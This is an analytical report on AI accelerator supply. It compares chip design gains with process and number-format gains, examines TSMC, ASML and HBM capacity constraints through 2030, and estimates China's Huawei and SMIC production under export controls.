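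However, Del Sozzo and colleagues count a GPU with two dies as one chip, so their trend does not measure performance per wafer. For example, Nvidia's B300 of 2025 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 2.3 times as many as the H100 of 2022, but it has two large dies where the H100 has one. The gain per die is only about 14 percent in three years. The two chips are made with closely related TSMC processes, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of design, and Nvidia has one of the best design teams in the world.

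At 4 bits, the B300 reaches about 3.5 times the H100's best speed per die, because the H100 has no 4-bit hardware. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, reaches 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second on each die, according to Shan and colleagues. That is about 2.5 times the B300's figure, but Rubin uses a finer process and more power per die. In this short series of chips, the large gains came with a shorter number format or a new process.

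Competing teams have also reached similar results. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic, although Nvidia had been five times as fast as AMD in 2017. The two companies' GPUs also have similar memory sizes and bandwidths, since both use HBM.

The study also measured how much the export rules reduce the performance of the best Nvidia chip that a restricted country can buy. Under the January 2025 rules, that chip was the H20, and the B300 had 23.6 times its total processing performance (TPP). The gap fell to 3.54 times after the United States agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to approved customers. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 to 2.57 times.

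Even 3.54 overstates the difference for some buyers. The B300 gets its high TPP from 4-bit arithmetic (14,000 trillion operations per second × 4 bits = 56,000), which the H200 does not support. For a company that trains its models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the B300 would be only 2.3 times as fast as the H200.

These gaps are between single chips, and the calculation assumes that the controls work and that nobody else sells a comparable chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gaps last, citing Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop rivals in Europe and America. The comparison is loose, because a country that copies a GPU design still needs a factory that can make it.

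### Why some sources are running out

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In Dally's examples, rounding to ordinary 4-bit integers can change a number by up to 33 percent, while rounding to values spaced on a logarithmic scale can change it by up to 9 percent. Nvidia's engineers reduced these errors by giving every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. Their small test chip ran BERT, an early language model, at 4 bits with almost no loss of accuracy.

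Dally presented this in 2023 as a direction for the future, but the B300, Rubin and Jalapeño all have 4-bit arithmetic now. A 2-bit number could take only four values. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking, and shorter formats also need extra steps to convert the numbers. Training may need more bits, and Tom's Hardware doubts in *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) that Jalapeño's 4-bit format would be enough for it.

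Designers have also used most of the area that 4-bit arithmetic frees. In theory, halving the bits allows four times as many multipliers in the same area, but Nvidia's chips usually did only twice as many operations. The B300 does about three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, and Jalapeño almost four times as many. Nvidia's matrix instructions still have an overhead of 16 percent, and removing it completely would reduce the energy they use by at most about 14 percent.

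Dies cannot grow much either, because a lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time and each die has to fit inside one rectangle. Nvidia's A100, at 826 square millimetres (*FHECore*, 2026), was already close to that limit. Since 2024 Nvidia has therefore put two dies into one package, which makes the GPU faster but uses twice as much of the wafer.

Smaller dies improve yield because a defect ruins less silicon, but large chips can already tolerate some defects. The full H100 design has 18,432 basic cores, and Nvidia sells versions with at most 16,896, so it can switch off defective ones.

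Memory bandwidth limits how much of its arithmetic capacity a chip can use. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the language model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, and uses all of them for every token. Those parameters take up 50 gigabytes. Jalapeño's memory delivers 15.4 terabytes per second, so reading them all once takes 3.2 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce at most about 310 tokens per second for one user, even with twice as many multipliers.

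Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. At its peak speed, Jalapeño could do the arithmetic for about 220 users in those 3.2 milliseconds, ignoring the memory their conversations take up. With fewer users, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs has grown by 32.5 percent a year relative to their memory bandwidth, or about fourfold every five years, so keeping the arithmetic units busy takes more and more users or better reuse of data.

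### The case for chips that only run models

Published peak speeds don't include this waiting, and a design that reduces it can do much more useful work without adding multipliers. Chips for inference (running a finished model) offer the best opportunity, because their designers know in advance how data will move.

Google's TPUs show how a better design can get more computing from the same wafer. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that the chip's matrix units use each input 128 times after fetching it, while those of Nvidia's A100 use it 4 times and so have to fetch data from on-chip memory more often. Google also found that raising the TPU's on-chip memory from 32 to 160 megabytes improved its performance by 18 percent. But on-chip memory takes up die area, so a larger share of the wafer goes to storage.

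Newer measurements come from Jalapeño, which OpenAI compared with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on performance per watt. That ratio is useful to a company short of electricity, but a company short of wafers or memory needs performance per wafer or per unit of memory. OpenAI divided each result by the chip's rated power, so multiplying by that power gives the output of each chip. The table below does this for peak throughput, counting two dies for each Blackwell GPU and using the memory sizes that Del Sozzo and colleagues list.

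| Model tested | Nvidia system | Work per watt | Work per chip | Work per main die | Work per gigabyte of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

(Jalapeño's result divided by Nvidia's.)

Jalapeño thus gets 1.5 to 2.2 times as much work from each main die, a large gain measured on working chips. But some of the gain comes from TSMC's newer manufacturing process, because Jalapeño uses a 3-nanometre process and Blackwell an older one. Rubin, which uses the same process as Jalapeño and a die of similar size, has about 30 percent more peak 4-bit arithmetic. Shan and colleagues still found that Jalapeño did more work per megawatt than Rubin did in its published July results, though the software for both chips was immature. They also report that Rubin delivers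 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell did at a similar stage, so general-purpose GPUs are improving quickly too.

OpenAI's most dramatic figure is 104 times the throughput of Nvidia's GB300 on DeepSeek R1. It applies at the GB300's fastest response speed for one user, where the chip delivers only 1 percent of its peak throughput. The figure matters to customers who will pay for very fast answers, but it does not mean one wafer can replace 104.

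A more extreme approach is to build the model itself into the chip. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a research design whose metal wires encode the parameters, so the chip never has to load them from memory. The design would produce an estimated 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times as many as a GPU, using 13,232 square millimetres of silicon, 16 times the area of an A100. At that ratio, the GPU produces only 45 tokens per second, far fewer than GPUs can produce when they serve many users together, so the real advantage would be much smaller, though it could still be large. The design's one-off costs are an estimated $59 million to $124 million, and each new model would need new chips.

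Faster design could itself lead to better specialised chips. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, explains that highly specialised chips can become obsolete when models change, and that long design cycles add to the risk. If AI cuts the design time, a company can commit to a more specialised chip with more confidence that the chip will still suit its models, though manufacturing would take months as before.

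Better software can also get more computing from a wafer, even one made years ago. By Dally's figures, Nvidia's software raised the A100's training speed by up to 2.5 times in two and a half years. AI that writes kernels could repeat some of this gain on installed chips within weeks, without a new tape-out.

### What 10 percent smaller matrix units are worth

OpenAI's claim that AI shrank Jalapeño's matrix units by 10 percent can be used to estimate how much more computing this kind of improvement gets from a wafer. The estimate depends on how much of the die these units fill, which OpenAI has not published. *DICE* (2026) notes that public figures for other GPUs are also scarce. The calculation here assumes that the units fill 20 percent of an 826-square-millimetre die, the size of the A100's.

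The smaller matrix units save 10 percent of 20 percent, or 2 percent of the die, which shrinks to 809 square millimetres. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter (300 millimetres) and *A* is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. The number of dies per wafer rises from 62.4 to 63.9, a gain of 2.4 percent. The gain would be 5 percent if the matrix units filled 40 percent of the die, and only 13 percent even if they filled all of it.

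A smaller die is also less likely to contain a defect. With one defect per 10 square centimetres and no spare circuits, the number of working dies in the 20 percent case would rise by about 4 percent. Spare circuits would reduce that extra benefit.

Designers can do better by keeping the die the same size and filling the freed space with more matrix units. If each unit is 10 percent smaller, 11 percent more fit in the same area, whatever share of the die they fill. OpenAI seems to have done something like this, since it says the optimised circuits let it fit more computing into the chip. The full 11 percent is useful only if the chip has enough power and its memory can keep up. Nvidia's GPUs improve by 11 percent in less than three months at the growth rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic.

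The circuit improvements OpenAI has reported are useful but small compared with the gains from tensor cores or shorter number formats, which came from new ideas about what a chip should do. AI could have a much larger effect if it began to find such ideas.

### The memory that design cannot supply

During an HBM shortage, the extra dies in the example above would sit unused, because each needs HBM and redesigning the logic doesn't increase the supply. Using the freed space for more matrix units avoids this problem, because the number of chips stays the same.

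Designers can reduce the demand on memory in several ways. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit parameters halves the space they take up. More on-chip memory reduces traffic to the HBM. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together. ServeTheHome reports that this can produce up to eight tokens for each pass through the large model. The technique saves bandwidth, but the large model still takes up as much space.

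So far, the measured savings in HBM from a new chip are small. The last column of the Jalapeño table shows that peak throughput per gigabyte of HBM is within 5 percent of Nvidia's on all three models. This comparison is rough, because the tests may not have filled the memory and Jalapeño uses a newer, faster generation of HBM. But it suggests that a company with a fixed supply of HBM could not have served many more users at peak throughput by switching from Blackwell to OpenAI's Jalapeño, even though it would have needed far fewer processor wafers and much less electricity.

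## How fast can chip factories and memory makers expand?

OpenAI's Jalapeño needs fewer processor wafers than Nvidia's Blackwell for the same work, but in 2026 OpenAI still had to compete for those wafers with every other large AI company. In May 2026, CNAS expected the AI chip shortage to last at least until the end of the year. Newer statements from the manufacturers suggest it will last much longer.

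### Processor wafers

TSMC used about 70 percent of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025. CNAS reports that since late 2025 it has used close to 100 percent, and sometimes more, by running machines beyond their planned rate and postponing maintenance. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Jalapeño all depend on this process. Customers have booked TSMC's capacity for the next process, 2-nanometre, through 2028. By May they had also booked all of a fourth factory in Arizona that TSMC had not begun to build.

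For several years AI companies avoided the need for new factories by outbidding smartphone makers for space on existing production lines. This works only until AI chips fill those lines. If AI chips take 10 percent of a line's wafers and need twice as many each year, they take 80 percent after three years, and the next doubling requires another factory. According to CNAS, production of AI computing power has grown more than threefold a year, though better chips account for part of that growth.

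TSMC is now expanding quickly. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. It is adding three 3-nanometre factories and converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. Converting equipment is faster than building factories, but it leaves less capacity for chips that still use the 5-nanometre process.

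TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In the third quarter TSMC shipped about 10 percent more wafers than in the second and still could not keep up with demand, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). That figure covers all wafers, so the supply of wafers for AI chips may have grown faster or more slowly.

A new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, Wei said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki. CNAS puts construction alone at two to four years, sometimes longer. On Wei's figures, a factory that TSMC starts at the end of 2026 will reach full output between about 2029 and 2031. The factories due to open in 2027 result from earlier decisions.

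### Lithography machines

TSMC also needs machines for these factories. In July it said that it planned its purchases with suppliers well in advance and expected no bottlenecks. Three months later ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, said it would not be able to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Both companies may be right if TSMC ordered early enough, in which case the shortage would fall mainly on chipmakers that ordered later.

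ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 in 2026, planned to increase capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and was considering another 30 percent for 2028. These increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Memory makers compete with foundries for ASML's equipment and accounted for 46 percent of its equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. ASML has begun a large expansion of its site, but will not complete the first phase until 2029.

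Faster EUV machines will help sooner. An ASML model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 for the current one, and ASML also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own. The new model could raise a factory's output by up to 13 percent without a larger cleanroom, but only if EUV is the slowest step.

### Memory

HBM uses three to four times as much wafer per gigabyte as ordinary working memory (DRAM), according to CNAS, which cites the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies. Vertical connections take up some of each die's area, and one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 98 percent chance of being good, only 78 percent of the stacks would work.

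Moving production to HBM therefore reduces the total amount of memory. Suppose a company processes 100,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM a month and moves 10,000 of them to HBM. Those 10,000 wafers now yield only as many gigabytes as 2,500 to 3,300 wafers of ordinary DRAM, so total output falls by about 7 percent. AI data centres need both kinds of memory, and phones and laptops need ordinary DRAM. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it could not get enough new servers.

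Memory makers used to offset such losses by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but CNAS notes that density improvements have stalled over the past decade. Most growth now has to come from new factories. Micron expects shipments of memory and storage chips to grow by a percentage in the low to mid 20s in each of the next two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* (2026). At 24 percent a year, output would be about 1.5 times as large after two years. The total bandwidth of HBM in AI chips has been growing more than fourfold a year. Faster generations of HBM explain some of that growth, and Micron expects HBM shipments to grow faster than ordinary DRAM shipments, but the difference between bandwidth growth and shipment growth is still very large.

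In October 2026, SK Hynix predicted that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030 (SK Hynix, 2026). It said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). The company also said demand for HBM was twice what it could deliver (Mediafax, *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta*, 2026).

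Sellers benefit from saying they are sold out, and buyers who fear a shortage sometimes order more than they need. SK Hynix's claim to have sold out through 2029 includes orders still under negotiation. Its signed contracts are better evidence, and they cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

New supply will arrive gradually. SK Hynix expects its M15X plant to reach full production by the end of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Speicherboom* (2026). TSMC's factory dates in the table below come from Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* and UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the company's October investor conference.

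| New capacity | Expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix's M15X memory plant, full production | End of 2026 | Hardwareluxx |
| TSMC's new 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan | First half of 2027 | Wccftech |
| TSMC's second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 | UDN |
| TSMC's 2-nanometre output, more than double that of 2026 | During 2027 | UDN |
| TSMC's additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2028 | UDN |
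| TSMC's 3-nanometre factory in Japan | 2028 | UDN |
| First phase of ASML's expansion in Eindhoven | 2029 | CNA |

### How the shortage moved

TSMC greatly expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity after the shortage of 2023, and by March 2026 SemiAnalysis described it as "tight but easing". Wafers and memory had meanwhile become scarcer. But TSMC still described its packaging capacity as short in July, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October TSMC promised to work with customers to provide enough.

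| Period | Tightest point | Who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Advanced packaging | CNAS |
| 2024–2025 | Electric power for data centres | CNAS |
| 2025, within chip production | Packaging and HBM | Epoch AI, cited by CNAS |
| January 2026 | Processor wafers | C. C. Wei of TSMC |
| March 2026 | Memory | Brad Lightcap of OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Memory, through 2030 | SK Hynix |
| October 2026 | Lithography machines, through 2028 | ASML |

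The two entries for 2025 are compatible because Epoch AI, a research institute, studied what limited the number of chips, while CNAS considered everything a company needs to use them. The later entries are harder to rank because each comes from a company describing its own part of the supply chain. Wafers and memory were both in very short supply in 2026, and which shortage was worse probably depended on the buyer.

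Contracts explain much of the difference in buyers' access to chips and memory. TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even when AI companies would pay more. Memory makers sell much of their output years ahead. A company that signed early may have enough wafers but lack electricity, while a rival with a finished data centre waits for memory. CNAS reports that some capacity is unavailable at any price because other customers already have contracts for it.

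A shortage of packaging capacity can limit even a very large buyer such as Google. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production by a quarter, from four million chips to three million, because TSMC lacked CoWoS packaging capacity. CNAS takes these figures from 24/7 Wall St., an investment website, and they are forecasts, so they are weaker evidence than production data would be. Google has used AI to lay out several generations of TPUs, but faster layout would not have relieved a packaging shortage.

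### Why manufacturers were slow to invest

Demand for AI chips rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, yet TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. CNAS attributes this partly to the pandemic. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in 2020, then found that other customers had taken their place. Buyers responded by ordering the same chips from several suppliers, and manufacturers expanded to meet the inflated demand. When the duplicate orders disappeared, the manufacturers had too much capacity and lost money.

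Several times, high prices have encouraged all the memory makers to build at once, and by the time the factories opened, supply exceeded demand and prices collapsed. More than 20 significant producers operated in the 1990s, and three large ones remain. Their managers know that building too much can bankrupt the company, which is worse than losing some sales by building too little.

TSMC faces a similar risk because a factory costs billions of dollars whether or not customers use it. Asked about AI demand, Wei said, "I'm also very nervous about it." An AI company that overestimates demand would lose less because it can cancel orders it has not signed for, while TSMC cannot return a factory it has already built.

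Longer contracts move some of this risk to buyers. Micron went from one five-year customer agreement to seven in a single quarter, according to an analyst quoted in Asianet Newsable's *No Stopping Micron For Now*, and planned to invest about $27 billion in its 2026 financial year, roughly double the previous year's investment. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers. These commitments make expansion much safer, but they cannot make up in 2026 for factories that companies did not start in 2023 and 2024.

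High profits might also make memory makers less eager to end the shortage. SK Hynix kept 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Such a company gains from selling more, but it would lose if all three producers expanded so much that prices fell. Their investment plans suggest that they intend to grow, though probably more slowly than their customers would like.

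### Could power be the real limit?

Some companies, including Microsoft in late 2025, have had more trouble getting electricity and finished data centres than getting chips. If the whole industry had this problem, the extra chips from new factories would sit unused.

CNAS cites data showing that an hour on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in early 2026 than it had several years before. The increase shows that working chips were scarce, but a shortage of either new chips or powered data centres could have caused it.

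Component prices are more informative. If data centres could not use more chips, companies would have less reason to compete for wafers and HBM, and memory makers would struggle to raise prices or sell output years ahead. TSMC also sent teams to the United States to inspect data centres and their power supply, and Wei said the cloud companies were ready, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but it would lose heavily if it built factories whose chips nobody could use, so its willingness to expand is fairly good evidence that data centres can use more chips.

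A lack of electricity may still have contributed to the chip shortage. Companies that expect to run out of power order fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand. Some of the manufacturers' caution in 2024 could have come from customers waiting for power. Electricity could also become the limiting factor again once the new factories open, especially if data centres take longer to connect to the grid than companies now expect.

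### AI inside the factory

If AI could make existing factories more productive, it might relieve the shortage before new ones are built. Engineers already use AI, or could use it, in at least three parts of manufacturing.

Computational lithography prepares the masks that carry a chip's pattern. Light blurs the tiny features of a modern chip as it passes through the optics, so a mask with the exact shape of the circuit would print the wrong shape. Software predicts the blurring and distorts the mask to compensate. This takes an enormous amount of calculation for a large chip. When Nvidia introduced its cuLitho software in 2023, it claimed that 500 of its GPU systems could do the work of 40,000 conventional ones and that the time for one mask could fall from two weeks to a single shift. Most of that gain comes from running the calculation on GPUs. Nvidia later said that generative AI, which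 proposes a nearly correct mask for conventional software to refine, made the process about twice as fast again.

This can save time between tape-out and the first wafers and produce masks that print more accurately, which helps yield. But preparing masks faster does not increase the number of wafers a factory can process once it has the masks.

Yield learning can add chips. Engineers photograph wafers during production, sort the defects by type and try to trace each type to a particular machine or step. AI can classify the images and search the records of thousands of wafers for patterns that people would miss. A simple formula shows how much this could be worth:

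yield ≈ *e*^(−*A* × *D*)

Here *A* is the area of a die and *D* is the number of defects per unit area. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 44 percent of dies the size of Nvidia's A100 would have no defects. If AI helped engineers remove a fifth of the defects, the share would rise to 52 percent, and each wafer would provide 18 percent more defect-free dies. The real gain would be smaller because spare circuits already make many imperfect dies usable, and it would shrink as a process matures and engineers fix the easy defects. Foundries keep their yields secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how much of an improvement came from AI.

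Engineers also have to tune each machine's recipe, which sets the gases, pressure, temperature, power and time it uses for one step. Testing a recipe uses up wafers and requires expensive measurements. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, studied whether AI could reduce the number of tests. They built a simulation in which players chose settings for etching a deep, narrow hole and paid for every test. Engineers competed with algorithms that used earlier results to choose the next test.

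The best engineer reached the target at a simulated cost of $105,000. Algorithms alone rarely beat that, because they ran many tests on settings that an experienced person would have ruled out. Engineers progressed slowly once they were close to the target. The cheapest method, at about $52,000, was to have the expert start and the algorithm finish.

Halving the cost of developing a recipe would be a large saving if the result held in a real factory. But Kanarik and colleagues simulated only one step, while a modern process has hundreds that affect one another. They also measured the cost of experiments rather than the time a new process takes to reach production. Newer AI systems may need less human guidance than the algorithms of 2023 did, but they would still have to test their recipes on real wafers.

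### What AI can't yet shorten

Better process recipes and faster yield learning could shorten the one to two years that a new factory needs after construction to reach full production. Suppose construction takes two and a half years and this ramp takes another year and a half. If AI halved the ramp, the factory would reach full output after three years and three months instead of four years. That would be a useful gain, but construction, the longest part of the work, would take just as long.

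Chip factories are slow to build because they need cleanrooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a die, and filtered air, pure water and chemicals supplied throughout the building. Chipmakers then have to install and adjust the machines. By October 2026, TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory and was installing equipment, but it expected to begin production in the third quarter of 2027, about ten months later. That was slightly earlier than it had planned.

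New manufacturing processes take even longer. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop A14, the successor to its 2-nanometre process, build the factories and reach high-volume production. AI could speed up some of the development, but volume production of A14 is due in 2028, so TSMC has already done much of that work.

ASML cannot quickly make many more lithography machines either. Even if it managed both planned increases, it would produce only about 70 percent more EUV machines in 2028 than in 2026. AI might help engineers get more wafers from each machine, as ASML's upgrades do, but that would not help a chipmaker that has no machines.

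The time a wafer spends in the factory is also hard to reduce. An EUV machine that processes 230 wafers an hour takes about 16 seconds per exposure, so even 25 exposures would take less than seven minutes of the 14 to 20 weeks that an advanced wafer needs. The rest of the time goes on hundreds of other steps, such as depositing, etching, cleaning and measuring layers, and on waiting for machines. AI can't speed up a chemical reaction without changing the recipe, which might damage the circuits. It could shorten the queues by scheduling wafers better, but that would not raise monthly output if the slowest machine is already busy all the time.

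## How much can China make, and can design make up the difference?

TSMC and the large memory makers cannot expand as fast as their customers would like, but they can buy the best machines, which Chinese manufacturers cannot. SMIC, the foundry that makes China's most advanced chips, has no EUV machines. One of its main customers is Huawei, the telecoms company whose Ascend chips are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, has only just begun to produce HBM.

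### Advanced chips from older machines

SMIC prints its chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. Immersion machines focus this light more sharply by placing a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* Even with immersion, one exposure can print only 28-nanometre-class features, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com.

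SMIC prints finer patterns by splitting one layer into several coarser patterns and exposing them in turn. In the simplest version, engineers print and etch every second line, then coat the wafer again and print the lines in between. SMIC reached 7 nanometres this way in 2022, which surprised most experts, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The extra steps take time and ruin some dies. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers, and each needs either one EUV exposure or three DUV exposures. DUV machines would have to expose each wafer 30 times instead of 10. If each exposure and its etching spoiled 1 percent of the dies, 90 percent would survive with EUV but only 74 percent would survive with DUV. An anonymous expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* says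 that making 5-to-7-nanometre chips without EUV costs several times as much as usual.

SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, Tom's Hardware reports. A new design usually goes through the factory twice, so a Chinese designer could lose about ten months compared with a TSMC customer. That is roughly the time OpenAI's team saved on the whole design of Jalapeño.

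### Why wafers are not Huawei's main shortage

Huawei has switched to smaller dies, and Epoch AI thinks SMIC's low yields are the likely reason. The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. In one example, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, the yield formula gives 18 percent for a die the size of the 910C's and 35 percent for one the size of the 950's, so the smaller dies would roughly double the working silicon from each wafer.

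Here design does make up for poor manufacturing, but it leaves Huawei with a weaker chip. The 950 has lower total processing performance than the 910C, as McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

On the same assumptions, a wafer would provide about 50 working dies for the Ascend 950, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million of these chips in 2026, which would take some 3,500 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Phone makers and other AI companies also want those wafers, and SMIC keeps its real yields secret. Still, Huawei would need only a small share of SMIC's capacity, so HBM supply limits it more than wafer supply does.

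### Foreign dies and stockpiled memory

Much of Huawei's output so far has depended on foreign parts. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, although US rules prohibited it. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* gives an earlier figure of two million dies and says TSMC stopped production when it discovered the deception. Three million dies are enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock to last about nine more months.

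Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls on it took effect around the end of 2024, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each if no package failed. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese HBM, smuggling or designs that use other memory.

### How many chips?

Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. McGuire cites the lowest figures, from the US Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis, and adds two scenarios of his own. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises a Bloomberg report based on accounts from people familiar with Huawei's plans. 3DTested gives JP Morgan's estimates for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei.

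| What the estimate covers | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese AI chips (US Commerce Department) | 200,000 | – | – | Official statement; McGuire gives no method |
| Huawei chips (SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire) | 200,000–300,000 | – | – | Estimated supply of dies, limited by HBM |
| Ascend 910C only (IEEE ComSoc) | About 300,000 | 600,000 | – | Huawei's plans, from Bloomberg's sources |
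| Huawei chips, median case (McGuire) | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | High end of published estimates for 2025, then assumed growth |
| Huawei chips, high case (McGuire) | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | Double the median case |
| Huawei chips (Epoch AI) | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | For 2026, the number of chips each source of memory can support |
| Huawei chips with Chinese HBM (Epoch AI) | – | 240,000 | – | CXMT's and XMC's HBM output and Huawei's share of it |
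| Cambricon chips (3DTested) | 25,000–30,000 | 300,000–350,000 | 450,000–480,000 | JP Morgan's estimate of output at SMIC |
| CXMT wafers for HBM, per month at year-end (SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI) | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | Estimated wafer starts |

Some of these figures differ because Bloomberg's sources described one model, while Epoch AI counted several. The low estimates for 2025 also assume that a shortage of HBM was already limiting Huawei's production, whereas Epoch AI calculates that stockpiled and smuggled memory filled the gap. Half of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, 750,000 units of the 950PR, don't use HBM.

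Slow production also makes the annual totals less certain. JP Morgan counts Cambricon's chips at the wafer stage, so some of the chips it counts for 2026 will reach customers in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, but Cambricon competes with Huawei for wafers and memory. Epoch AI's figure for smuggled HBM is especially uncertain because it is inferred from unusual rises in two distributors' revenue.

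The estimates are much closer when converted into computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 2026 chip output will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's will equal 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's total. McGuire's high case also puts Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027.

Epoch AI also estimated how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and separated the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

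gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

This gives 73 × 2.7, or about 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. CXMT's expansion closes much of the memory gap, while Nvidia's faster chips widen the other gap. Design matters more to Huawei as memory becomes less scarce, but Nvidia's designers will also have better manufacturing processes to work with.

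### What the Ascend roadmap adds

In September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The specifications below come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and the dates for 2027 onwards come from The Straits Times.

| Chip | Launch | 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
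|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 quadrillion | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 quadrillion | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | From early 2027 | 2 quadrillion | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 quadrillion | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

By this measure, Nvidia's H100 from 2022 is about as fast as Huawei's Ascend 960, and Nvidia's B300 from 2025 is faster than the Ascend 970. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation and to launch an Ascend 980 in 2029.

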